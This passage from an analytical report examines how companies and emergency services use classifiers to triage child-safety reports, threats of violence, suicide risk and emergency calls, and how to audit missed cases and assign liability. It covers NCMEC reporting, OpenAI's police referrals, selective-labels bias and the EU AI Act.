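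The new categories are harder for software to detect than the old one. A program can recognise a known abuse image by its hash, a digital fingerprint shared by every exact copy, but to recognise enticement it has to interpret a conversation and estimate the ages of the people in it. Of the 1.4 million enticement reports, NCMEC counted just over 800 (about 0.06%) in which an offender travelled to meet a child. These are among the cases in which a delay of hours matters most.

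In September 2025, Meta and NCMEC introduced a label for sexual messages to children without aggravating factors, so that these reports would not go straight to the specialist police task forces. According to Meta, a coding error at NCMEC, after the classification step, sent them there anyway until January 2026. Meta says that fixing the error cut the number of its reports reaching the task forces by about 45%, not counting reports about abuse images.

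Suppose a task force with a load of 95% spends half its working time on reports of this kind. Removing 45% of those reports would lower its load to about 74%. By the same formula as for the single ambulance, the average wait would fall from 19 times the average job length to 2.8 times. A routing error of this size could therefore cause most of the delay for every child in that queue, even if the classifier were perfect.

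#### Why companies send too much

Companies have a reason to over-report, because the law penalises them for knowingly failing to report but not for reporting too much. The police do most of the work that a false alarm creates. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad for a company as a needless report, the company minimises its expected losses by reporting everything with more than a 0.01% chance of being a real danger. If the police think a miss is 200 times as bad as a wasted tip, they would want a threshold of about 0.5%. The police therefore receive far more reports than they can use, even though each side acts sensibly by its own priorities.

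In August 2026, four months after Grassley opened an inquiry into the eight companies, NCMEC told him that all of them had significantly improved their reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Amazon withdrew its false positives and now has people check what its software finds on the public web before reporting it. Grindr resubmitted about 7,000 reports with locations and promised 54,000 more.

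Adding a location to a report has almost no downside, but a company that raises its threshold to send fewer reports also drops some real cases, and the people who receive the reports can't see which ones. Meta says it plans a broader recalibration to send the task forces fewer low-priority reports. It could estimate how many real cases this would miss by having reviewers read a random sample of the conversations it no longer reports.

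The law can also reduce the number of reports regardless of their quality. The European Union's permission for platforms to voluntarily scan for abuse images lapsed on 3 April 2026. During an earlier lapse, reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*.

### Files that no employee has opened

American police often need a warrant to open a file that a company has reported. The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government but not by private companies, and courts let police repeat a search that a company has already made, as long as they go no further. An officer may therefore look at a photograph that a reviewer at the company has already looked at. If only software has examined it, the officer would be the first person to see it and might be searching further than the company did.

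U.S. appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that software has matched to known abuse images. In United States v. Wilson (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to such images, and no employee had opened them. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the officer who opened them needed a warrant. A year earlier, in United States v. Miller, the appeals court that covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee had accepted a match without a warrant because it made the files' contents virtually certain. Officers therefore often get a warrant to avoid losing a conviction on appeal. Analysts at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) face a similar limit, because another appeals court treated NCMEC as part of the government in United States v. Ackerman (2016).

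This weakens triage, because nobody can rank an unopened file by what it shows. NCMEC avoids this problem for images it already knows. Its analysts have labelled 77.1 million files with details such as the child's estimated age and whether there is violence, and its systems recognise those files when companies report them again. Just over half of the images companies reported in 2025 were repeats. One child's images have appeared more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

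New images have no label and are the most likely to show a child whose abuse is still going on, so the need for a warrant delays the police most in the most urgent cases. A classifier can flag a new image as likely abuse, but this is less certain than a match, and the reasoning in Miller would give weaker support for opening the image without a warrant.

To get a warrant or other court order, an officer also has to explain to a judge why the evidence is good enough. According to Meta's letter, when its software concluded that a self-declared adult was a child, the reports didn't explain why, so police could not get a judge's permission to request the records. In March 2025, Meta rewrote the explanation. It also began including users' profile descriptions and at least 30 messages of conversation in reports based on text.

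Companies could solve much of the problem by having an employee look at each file before reporting it. The industry's 2025 reports contained 61.8 million files. At 10 seconds each, viewing them all would take about 172,000 hours, or a year's work for about 95 people. The team would have to be several times larger, because looking at such images all day harms people and some videos need more than 10 seconds. That is still a small expense for companies of this size, and the check would also catch false positives such as Amazon's.

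One difficulty is that more employees would see innocent users' private photographs whenever the software is wrong. Another is that Congress can't simply order companies to search, because a company that searches on the government's orders may count as the government's agent, and the Fourth Amendment would then apply to the company.

### The account that OpenAI did not report

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Turki (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary and "grossly insufficient".

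O'Leary (2026), a vice president at OpenAI, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company's automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human review. The reviewers banned the account for breaking the rules but did not refer it to the police because they found no "credible and imminent planning", so a more accurate classifier would not have changed the outcome.

A referral would have given the police a chance to prevent the attack, but nobody can know whether they would have prevented it. They would have had to act on conversations from eight months before the attack, and to keep acting.

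#### What a stricter or looser rule does

OpenAI has since loosened its rule to cover users who never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose reviewers see 100,000 flagged accounts in a year, and 10 belong to people who will attack someone. Each future attacker has a 50% chance of mentioning a target and, independently, a 50% chance of mentioning a weapon and a time. For everyone else, including novelists, gamers and people who are merely angry, each chance is 5%.

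| Details needed for a referral | Future attackers referred, of 10 | Other people referred |
|---|---|---|
| Target, means and timing | about 1 | about 12 |
| Any two of them | 5 | about 725 |
| Any one of them | about 9 | about 14,300 |

Lowering the threshold from three details to two adds about 190 referrals for each additional attacker reported. Lowering it from two to one adds about 3,600. If the police stop one in five of the attackers they hear about, each additional attack prevented requires about 950 extra referrals in the first case and 18,000 in the second. Most people would probably accept 950 police inquiries to prevent a school shooting, if the inquiries were brief and careful. At 18,000, the harm to people wrongly referred and the drain on police time become serious objections.

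The real figures could differ widely. A novelist planning a murder scene is quite likely to specify the victim, the weapon and the hour, so even the strictest rule would flag more innocent people than the table suggests. Only a reviewer who reads the surrounding conversation can tell these cases from real threats, and that takes time.

#### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had been revising its criteria for several months, with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Under the new rule, the company would refer the June 2025 account. The letter does not describe a search through older bans for other cases that the new rule would catch. A company has good reason to run such a search each time it loosens its rule, and the search takes little work because reviewers have already removed most false alarms.

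OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems, and better detection of banned users who return. The attacker had been using a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the police released her name. A banned user may still be dangerous, but the company can no longer see what they write. If they return unnoticed, reviewers see a new user with no history.

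ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such conversations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). These measures deny the user help with a plan, but they may also cut off messages that would have shown a reviewer how serious the plan was. A pause should therefore prompt a review of the user's whole conversation history.

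#### Two hundred referrals, and the case against more

OpenAI disclosed on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say which countries were involved or how many referrals led to arrests. From the total alone, the share of referrals that involved real threats could be almost anything. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but hasn't committed to publishing any particular figures.

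In one of the two news stories that OpenAI cited as evidence, a Brazilian farmer was accused of discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Whether or not he is guilty, half a conversation is poor evidence of intent, and OpenAI could easily send both halves.

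Opponents of a lower threshold can point to people who fear their own thoughts. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) include violent thoughts among the mental health crises they want language models to recognise. They note that someone who writes "I'm afraid I'll hurt someone" may have an anxiety disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Such a person needs a therapist, and a police visit could confirm their fear that they are dangerous.

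Privacy also affects how many attackers the system can find. People tell a chatbot things they would tell nobody else, and some will stop if they expect it to report them. In the table, referring people on one detail instead of two raises the share of future attackers referred from 50% to 87.5%. That gain disappears if 43% of future attackers stop telling the chatbot their plans (1 − 50 ÷ 87.5). Going from three details to two still helps unless at least 75% stop. These objections are therefore much stronger against a very low threshold than against the change OpenAI made.

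A company also has options between a ban and a call to the police, much like the middle group between flagged and unflagged messages. It could send doubtful cases to a crisis team or have a second reviewer check them after a week. OpenAI planned a feature that lets adult users name a trusted contact, who may be notified when the user needs support.

### People at risk of suicide

Crisis services use predictions of suicide risk mainly to decide whom to answer first. Crisis Text Line, an American text-message service, scores new conversations and moves the people who seem at highest risk to the front of its queue. If the software misses someone at high risk, that person waits longer, but a counsellor still answers.

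A platform that sends the police to someone's home uses the same kind of prediction for a much more serious response. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 models and found that most ranked people well overall. Yet in most of the models that predicted deaths, no more than 1% of the people flagged went on to die by suicide. Such a score can help order a queue, but it can't justify a visit on its own. These models predicted risk over months or years, and a message describing a plan for tonight is much stronger evidence.

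An unneeded police visit can do harm. Officers may use force or take the person to hospital against their will, and neighbours or family may learn something the person had kept private. Afterwards, the person may never again tell anyone how they feel. Crisis lines have an advantage because a counsellor can talk to the person before deciding whether to involve emergency services. The 988 Lifeline, the American national crisis line, says that fewer than 2% of its calls lead to an emergency dispatch.

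The choice between a counsellor and the police can follow from the cost rule. Let B be the benefit of a police visit to someone in immediate danger and H the harm that a visit does to anyone who receives one. A visit is better than nothing when p × B > H. Now suppose that a message from a counsellor brings half the benefit and a hundredth of the harm. It is better than nothing when p × 0.5B > 0.01H. The police are better than the counsellor only when

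p × B − H > p × 0.5B − 0.01H, which means p > 1.98 × H/B

If the harm of a police visit is 5% of its benefit to someone in danger, the platform should do nothing when the probability of danger is below 0.1%, offer a counsellor between 0.1% and about 10%, and send the police only above that. If the only choice were between a police visit and doing nothing, the threshold for a visit would be 5%, so a platform without a counsellor to offer will send the police to more people than it should.

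Little is known about what happens to people after platforms report them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that Facebook had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. That figure doesn't show how many of them were in danger or whether being reached helped them.

Meta's reports to NCMEC show how hard it is to choose the threshold for an alert. Meta says that NCMEC asked it to limit its suicide alerts to the most urgent cases so that staff could keep up. NCMEC then told Congress of 11 occasions in 2025 on which Meta had failed to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts. Both accounts can be true, since a higher threshold produces fewer alerts and more misses. The 11 cases are a poor guide to the total, because NCMEC could find failures only in reports that Meta had sent. Meta has since updated its training and its rules for escalating such reports.

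Companies increasingly notify parents about danger signals from teenagers. Instagram tells parents who use its supervision tools when their child repeatedly searches for terms related to suicide or self-harm. Gizmodo reported that ChatGPT's rule for adults who write about harming themselves has been to respond with sympathy and steer them towards help, while threats against others go to human review. For teenagers with linked accounts, OpenAI may notify parents when its system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm, and it shares only what parents or emergency responders need to protect the child (OpenAI, 2025). A false alarm to a parent usually does less harm than one to the police. It can do more harm if the child is in distress because of that parent, so reviewers should check for this before notifying the parent.

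#### How well language models recognise a crisis

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues tested language models on messages from people who might be in crisis. They chose 2,252 messages from more than 239,000 in 12 public collections and defined six kinds of crisis: suicidal thoughts, self-harm, acute anxiety, violent thoughts, drug abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking. A seventh label meant no crisis. Four experts and three language models labelled 206 of the messages. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, agreed most closely with the experts, so the researchers used it to label the other 2,046.

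Five models then answered each of those 2,046 messages three times, giving about 30,700 replies. Another language model, checked beforehand against expert ratings, scored each reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek-V3.2 rarely gave harmful replies. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast did so much more often, and replies about suicide and self-harm were among the worst.

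GPT-4o-mini was the best of the three models at recognising a crisis but among the worst of the five at responding to one. GPT-5-nano was the reverse. A company can't assume that a model that detects danger well will also respond to it well, just as OpenAI couldn't assume that an account flagged by its classifier would be reported to the police.

The five models handled direct statements of risk fairly reliably, but all of them did poorly with indirect or ambiguous signs and often gave stock replies that didn't fit the person's situation. Someone who only hints at risk is therefore more likely to get a generic answer and, where similar software ranks the queue, to be placed lower in it.

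Newer models may do better. The test used single short messages, which made it harder in one respect, because some dangers become clear only over a long conversation. It was easier than real use in another respect, because the researchers chose messages to cover every kind of crisis, whereas a platform has to find a few such messages among millions of ordinary ones. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues also point out that earlier studies in which language models matched clinicians at detecting suicidal thoughts typically used structured text or text that clinicians had written, and people in distress seldom write that way.

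## Finding the urgent cases a filter has hidden

A flood team that reads its 545 flagged messages and finds 45 urgent ones knows that its classifier's precision is 8%. It can't work out recall without knowing how many of the 9,505 unflagged messages are also urgent. If there are 5, recall is 90%. If there are 95, recall is 32%, but the team's day would look the same. Staff notice over-triage because it wastes their time, but under-triage creates no extra work that day to alert them.

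Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which a decision about a case determines whether anyone learns its true outcome. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized it in 2017 in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them.

A classifier with high precision can still perform poorly. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a language model that labelled job adverts as remote or not passed a precision check but missed many remote jobs. In some groups, up to 26% of the adverts it had not labelled remote were remote.

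Tuning software to the errors staff can see makes the problem worse. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes a credit-screening system in which analysts review every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so they don't see most misses. If the flood team did the same, it would see all 500 false alarms and, on average, a quarter of one missed message. Almost every error it saw would be a reason to raise the threshold, which would hide more urgent messages. To correct for this, the team would have to count each miss in the 5% sample 20 times.

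### How old neglect enters the training data

A classifier trained on past cases has the same blind spot. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), it estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the probability that a case with features X is urgent given that a person already thought so and acted, rather than P(Y | X), the probability for any case with those features. The paper's remedy is to treat a case as non-urgent when staff consistently set similar cases aside. This works if staff agree because they are right, but if they share a prejudice, the model reproduces it.

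Sometimes the label a model is trained on is a decision made by staff. A London study trained models to predict whether ambulance crews would take patients who had fainted to hospital. *Building a Machine Learning-based Ambulance Dispatch Triage Model for Emergency Medical Services* objects that the crews' decision is not an accurate or objective measure of severity. If crews too readily left some kinds of patients at home, the model would learn that such patients are not very ill.

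The model may rank unserved people in the wrong order. Suppose a model sees only a call-taker's notes and learns only from callers who were sent ambulances. Of 1,000 callers whose notes sound mild, 20 are gravely ill. The call-taker hears something wrong in the voices of 10 of them and sends ambulances, and also sends ambulances to 10 callers who turn out to be fine. Of 1,000 callers whose notes sound alarming, 200 are gravely ill, and 800 get an ambulance, 160 of whom are gravely ill. Among callers sent ambulances, 50% of those with mild notes and 20% of those with alarming notes are gravely ill, so the model ranks mild notes as more urgent. Among callers not sent one, the rates are about 1% for mild notes and 20% for alarming notes.

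| Callers | Gravely ill, mild notes | Gravely ill, alarming notes |
|---|---|---|
| Got an ambulance | 10 of 20 (50%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Got no ambulance | 10 of 980 (1%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

A model trained on the callers who got an ambulance would rank callers with mild notes as more urgent than those with alarming notes, which is the reverse of the correct order for callers who got none.

In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from emergency patients whose doctors had ordered an invasive test for blocked arteries. Among tested patients, the models predicted who would get a stent or bypass with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.77, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among untested patients, their AUC for predicting death or a serious heart problem within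 30 days was 0.38 to 0.48.

The two outcomes differ, which could explain part of the drop. But models trained on types of heart attack that usually show up on an electrocardiogram reached 0.68 to 0.71 on the same untested patients. A model trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal electrocardiogram, scored 0.31. A dispatch service can apply this by training a text model only on emergencies that the text can reveal and testing it on callers who got no ambulance.

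### The feedback loop

When a service retrains its software on its own results, it can perpetuate an old imbalance. Suppose two districts, North and South, each send 1,000 messages a day, of which 5% are urgent. The team can read 200 a day in total. In the past it read more from North, so its records contain 60 urgent messages from North and 40 from South.

1. The software divides the reading in proportion to the records, so the team reads 120 messages from North and 80 from South.
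2. At 5%, the team finds 6 urgent messages from North and 4 from South.
3. The records now show 66 and 44, which is still 60% and 40%.

After 100 days the records show 660 cases for North and 440 for South, which is ten times as much apparent evidence of a difference that does not exist. If the software instead had the team read only messages from the district with more recorded cases, the team would find 10 urgent messages a day from North and none from South, and South's record would never grow.

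*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a mathematical model to study software that decides where police patrol. In the model, an officer visits one of two areas each day, with a probability equal to that area's share of the recorded crimes, and adds any crime found there to the record. If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of visits depends on the starting records and on luck. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the software eventually sends the officer only to the second area, although nearly half of the crime is in the first.

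Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive wherever the officer goes. Let λ be the first area's true share of crime, and κ the combined weight of both areas' reports divided by the weighted difference between the rates at which officers find crime. The first area's long-run share of patrols is then:

(1 + κ)/2 − √(((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ)

With rates of 10% and 11%, the first area's correct share is 47.6%. It gets 46.4% if reports and patrol findings count equally, but 37.6% if reports make up only a tenth of the weight. In triage, the counterpart to these reports is evidence that arrives regardless of the software's output, such as hospital records. This evidence helps only if neglected people appear in it.

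Ensign and colleagues also showed that changing the data fed to the model can prevent the loop. In the flood example, dividing the number of urgent messages found by the number of messages read gives 5% in both districts (6 of 120 and 4 of 80). This works only while the team keeps reading some messages from South.

### Reading a sample of the unflagged pile

The most direct way to find hidden cases is to read a random sample of the unflagged messages. Suppose the team reads 300 and finds none urgent. If a share p of the unflagged messages is urgent, the chance of finding none in 300 is about (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. So the team can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged messages are urgent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a shortcut to surgeons who have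 not yet had a particular complication. If none of n patients had it, the upper limit on its rate is 3/n, as long as n is above 30.

One per cent of 9,505 is 95 messages, so an audit that finds no urgent messages is still compatible with a recall of only 32%. In the example, the filter has hidden 5 urgent messages, and a sample of 300 has an 85% chance of containing none of them. Reading the sample takes about 83 minutes.

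Proving that recall is at least 90% takes far more work. To rule out 6 or more hidden urgent messages, the team would have to read about 3,700 unflagged messages without finding an urgent one. That would take 17 hours. Even if only 5 were hidden, which would meet the 90% target, the team would pass this check only 8% of the time.

An online platform or a dispatch centre can spread the review over a year. At 300 cases a week, staff read 15,600, and if none is urgent, the upper limit on the share of urgent cases falls to about 0.02%, or 2 cases in a pile of 9,505. Pooling the weekly samples assumes that neither the software nor the incoming cases have changed, so staff also need to watch for drift, as Spangler and colleagues did when they tracked dispatchers' compliance with their model over the Swedish trial.

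Auditors can also miss urgent messages, especially because so few of the unflagged messages are urgent. If an auditor reads 300 messages and finds none urgent, the upper limit on hidden urgent messages is about 95, but it rises to about 135 if the auditor overlooks 30% of urgent messages. The team can measure the auditor's miss rate by mixing known urgent messages into the sample.

#### Favouring cases just below the threshold

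Most messages in a random sample are almost certainly harmless. If scores follow the bell curves used earlier, the 1,000 unflagged messages with the highest scores contain about 3.5 of the 5 misses, and the other 8,505 contain about 1.5. If the team reads 200 messages from the top band and 100 from the rest, its chance of finding at least one hidden case is about 55%, compared with 15% for a random sample of 300.

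The team then has to weight what it finds. Each message it reads from the top band represents 5 messages (1,000 ÷ 200), and each one from the rest represents about 85 (8,505 ÷ 100). If it finds one urgent message in the top band and none below, it should estimate that 5 urgent messages are hidden. Without weights it would estimate about 32 (9,505 ÷ 300), which is too high because it sampled more heavily where misses are common.

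*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) lists this method, inverse probability weighting, among the classical ways to handle missing outcomes. Old records are a poor basis for it because nobody knows exactly why staff acted on some cases and not others. When Schubert and colleagues simulated the problem, weights based on the true selection probabilities corrected the reversed ranking, but weights calculated only from the model's inputs did not. An audit team knows the true probabilities because it chose them.

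A team that concentrates on the top band may miss urgent messages in the rest. Even if it reads 100 messages from the rest and finds none urgent, about 250 urgent ones could still be there. Messages the classifier can't read at all, such as Nepali in Latin letters, may also score near zero instead of just below the threshold. The team should therefore keep reading some low-scoring messages and sample each language separately.

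### Hospital records and trigger events

Ambulance services can often find out what happened to a caller afterwards. Because Denmark keeps a cardiac arrest registry, researchers in the Copenhagen trial could count the arrests that its model and its dispatchers missed. Without outside records, a study can easily leave out the worst errors. The Swedish paper *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* included only calls that led to an ambulance, so it could not include callers who were wrongly refused one.

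Reading every linked record takes a lot of time, so hospitals use trigger tools, which are lists of events that suggest an earlier mistake, to choose records for review. *Using trigger tools to identify triage errors by ambulance dispatch nurses*, a 2020 study by Spangler, Edmark and colleagues, adapted the method to emergency calls in two Swedish regions, where nurses used decision support software with fixed clinical guidelines.

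The researchers followed 1,089 adults whom dispatch nurses had referred to non-emergency care over four months. Within seven days, 258 of them (24%) visited an emergency department, which triggered a review. Two senior nurses read the hospital records from those visits and passed 80 doubtful cases to a group that included both centres' medical directors. The group reviewed the records and listened to the calls. It counted a case as avoidable harm only if a prompt ambulance could have helped and the dispatcher's questioning had been inadequate.

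Six cases met that definition. One patient with an inflamed bowel got antibiotics late, which may have contributed to permanent harm, and several elderly patients waited in pain. None of the six was in the regions' incident reports. The software's guidelines would have called for an ambulance in all six cases, but the nurses had not used the software in three and had overridden it in the other three.

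All six patients were admitted to hospital within 73 hours of the call. Spangler and colleagues therefore suggest reviewing only patients admitted within three days, which would require less than a tenth as many records as random sampling. The researchers derived the three-day limit from these six cases, so another service should begin with a longer period.

The method works only for patients who can be traced. The researchers excluded 787 of the 1,876 eligible patients (42%), most often because the call record had no valid identity number. Numbers were missing for 30% of callers referred to non-emergency care, compared with 9% of all patients. Often this was because someone else had phoned or the patient was confused or drowsy, and such patients may well be at higher risk. If harm were as common among the excluded patients as among the others, the study would have missed about four more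 cases.

The reviewers also had to judge whether each hospital visit was related to the call. When both nurses read the same month of records, they agreed 78% of the time. They worked for the regions they were checking. The definition leaves out patients who got worse in ways a dispatcher could not have foreseen, which is fair to the dispatcher but makes the service look safer than it was for patients.

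Packendorff, Magnusson and colleagues have since developed a national trigger tool for Swedish ambulance care (*Development of a trigger tool to identify harmful incidents, no harm incidents*, 2024). A phone line answered by a voice agent could use a simpler trigger that needs no identity number, such as a 911 call from the same phone number within three days. Disaster teams could look for a second request for help from the same account, or compare the unflagged messages with the addresses where rescuers later found people.

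### Running a model silently before launch

In a silent trial, a model scores real cases as they arrive, but staff do not see the scores. *STEP* (2026) cites a review that found 75 such evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. Silent trials are good for measuring recall because staff still handle every case the old way, so they learn what happened to people the filter would have hidden. They help much less with flood messages, since nobody was reading most of them before.

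Silent trials can also reveal failures that tests on old data miss. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 on new patients, whose ages differed and whose scans came in a different format. After the researchers corrected for these and other changes, its AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

A silent trial can't show whether staff would trust the scores too much, because they never see them. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) says that such a trial tests technical and workflow suitability, and that a separate comparison is needed to measure the benefits and unnecessary reviews that alerts cause. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that silent trials have no formal guidelines and that some have used measures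 with no clinical value.

A service can also continue part of the silent trial after launch. In Kenya, the Penda clinics showed an AI tool's warnings to one group of clinicians and ran it unseen for the others (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025). This let them compare the groups on cases where the tool produced a warning, whether or not the clinicians saw it. A dispatch centre could do the same by sending a random 2% of calls past the filter to a person. Those callers would wait longer if the filter works well, so the share should be small.

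### Complaints and published audits

Complaints are the easiest evidence to collect, but they miss the most cases. If a service's filter hides 20 emergencies a year and each has a 5% chance of leading to a complaint, there is a 36% chance that the service will receive none that year, so a year without complaints doesn't show that the filter is safe. People can't complain about software they never knew was involved, and when someone dies alone, there may be nobody to complain on their behalf. A single complaint can still reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to look for, and staff should use it to search for similar cases.

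The Swedish trigger study is a published audit by a service's own staff, although it checked nurses' decisions, not a classifier's. There is little research of this kind on dispatch software. Lee and colleagues reviewed 18 studies and described one as an analysis of errors after launch. None of the 11 that developed a model checked whether its predicted probabilities matched the observed rates, as the cost rule requires.

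Services and companies publish counts of what their software did, such as Arlington's automated interactions and OpenAI's police referrals, more readily than they publish its recall, the share of urgent cases it flagged. To publish recall, a service would need to report how many unflagged cases its staff had read, how it chose them, how many were urgent, and the upper limit on how many urgent cases could still be hidden.

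## Who answers for a missed emergency

A family that sues over a missed emergency needs many of the same records as an auditor, but only for one call. Suppose a woman phones because her husband is sweating and his jaw aches. Software analyzing the call puts the probability of a heart attack at 6%. The ambulance service set the software to raise an alarm at 10%, so the screen suggests a nurse line. The dispatcher transfers the call, an ambulance arrives four hours later, and the man dies.

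An ambulance would have gone at once if the software company had built a better model, if the service had chosen a threshold of 5%, or if the dispatcher had ignored the suggestion. The family would have to prove something different against each. The last row of the table covers a related case, in which someone writes online about a danger and the platform tells nobody.

| Defendant | What the family would have to show | Records it would need |
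|---|---|---|
| Software company | The model was defective, or the company hid a known weakness | The score, the model version, test results by type of caller, what the company told the service |
| Ambulance service | It owed this caller a duty and chose the tool or threshold carelessly | The threshold, who chose it and why, audits of unflagged calls, ambulance waits |
| Dispatcher | A reasonable dispatcher who heard the same call and saw the same screen would have sent an ambulance | The recording, what the screen showed and when, whether the dispatcher overrode it, training, workload |
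| Online platform | The law required it to act on what it knew | The flag, the reviewer's notes, the reporting criteria at the time |

The family must also prove that the delay caused the death. Suppose that of 100 such patients, 60 die even if an ambulance comes at once, and 90 die after a four-hour wait. The delay kills 30 people, but nobody can tell which 30. Each of the 90 families can show only a one-in-three chance that the delay caused the death, and civil courts usually require more than one in two, so all 90 could lose. Some American states, including Washington, let patients claim for a lost chance of survival in medical cases. Elsewhere, a regulator with data on all 100 patients could detect harm that no single family can prove.

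### Suing over a missed call

One missed heart attack doesn't prove that the software was defective, because a classifier with 90% recall misses one emergency in ten even when it works as promised. A patient's family would have a stronger case if the model missed most heart attacks in callers who mention jaw pain, and the company knew this and didn't warn the service. American courts are still working out when software counts as a product, which matters because product law can make a company liable without proof of carelessness. Some states also limit companies' liability. In Texas, developers of software used in 911 service are liable only for gross negligence, recklessness or intentional misconduct.

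The case against the ambulance service depends largely on the threshold. A 10% threshold minimizes expected harm only if a missed heart attack is 9 times as bad as a needless ambulance trip. The patient's probability was 6%, so sending the ambulance was worthwhile if a miss is more than about 16 times as bad, and most people would think it is. Learned Hand, an American judge, proposed a similar test of negligence in 1947, comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. The service could reply that its only free ambulance was needed for a patient with a higher probability. The family would need records of the other calls waiting at the time to check that.

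Courts in many American states give the service a further defence, holding that it owes its duty to the public as a whole unless it has created a special relationship with one person. In DeLong v. County of Erie (1983), a 911 operator in New York State promised a woman help but took down the wrong address, and an intruder killed her. The state's highest court upheld an award to her family because she had relied on the promise. A flood victim whose message was never flagged has received no promise and spoken to no official, so that argument would probably fail. People whose messages a filter hides completely may therefore have the hardest time getting compensation.

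Washington's courts have been more open to claims about medical calls. In Norg v. City of Seattle (2023), an ambulance crew went to the wrong building after a call about a heart attack. The state Supreme Court allowed the claim because the city had a duty to take reasonable care once it undertook to respond.

The other defence is immunity. Many states protect 911 services and their staff from claims of ordinary negligence, so a family has to show gross negligence or worse. Failing to think about a threshold might not meet that standard, but evidence that officials ignored a written warning could help to meet it. Governments are also often immune for policy decisions, and choosing a threshold looks like one. Washington's Supreme Court limited this protection in King v. City of Seattle (1974), holding that a government must show it consciously weighed the risks and advantages.

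A local technology review can provide evidence that officials weighed a system's risks. According to the City of Seattle, its surveillance ordinance requires the council to review and approve new surveillance technology before a department acquires it. Seattle never put its dispatch software through this process. The city therefore has less evidence that officials weighed the software's risks, though the lack of a review doesn't prove that the software harmed anyone.

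Contracting out part of the response makes it harder to say who is responsible. Seattle's fire chief told the council that nurse-line calls had left the department's system, and committee chair Bob Kettle replied that the average caller may not make that distinction, according to the trade site FireRescue1. A family would probably sue both the city and the contractor, as the estate in the nurse-line case did.

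Federal advice on AI in 911 centres, such as the material from NTIA and CISA, isn't binding, and neither are the standards published by professional bodies such as the National Emergency Number Association (NENA). But a family can cite these documents in court as evidence of what a careful service would have done. Guidance that advised centres to log every prompt and sample the unflagged calls would therefore have some legal effect without a new law.

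The dispatcher is unlikely to pay damages personally, since employers are usually liable for their staff and immunity often covers both. But a dispatcher can still be investigated, lose the job or be named in the news. The fairest test is whether a reasonable dispatcher would have accepted the suggestion, which depends on what the screen showed. A dispatcher who saw only "suitable for nurse line" had less reason to question it than one who also saw a 6% probability of a heart attack.

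### The European Union's rules for emergency triage

The EU's AI Act instead sets duties in advance for uses it classes as high-risk. Point 5(d) of Annex III covers AI meant to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch emergency services or set their priority, and to triage emergency patients.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat software that listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency and advises the call-taker as high-risk, even though the call-taker decides. They also treat a chatbot that judges the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service as high-risk. A European service that used prompts like Seattle's would therefore probably have to meet the high-risk rules.

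The draft leaves out software that only transcribes calls, even if it picks out keywords. This exclusion is questionable because a transcript that garbles a symptom or street name can mislead both the call-taker and any classifier that reads it. The draft also leaves out general disaster forecasting, including software that detects new topics on social media. It would cover a program that ranks flood messages if the service meant the program to decide when or where to send rescuers.

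#### What companies and services must do

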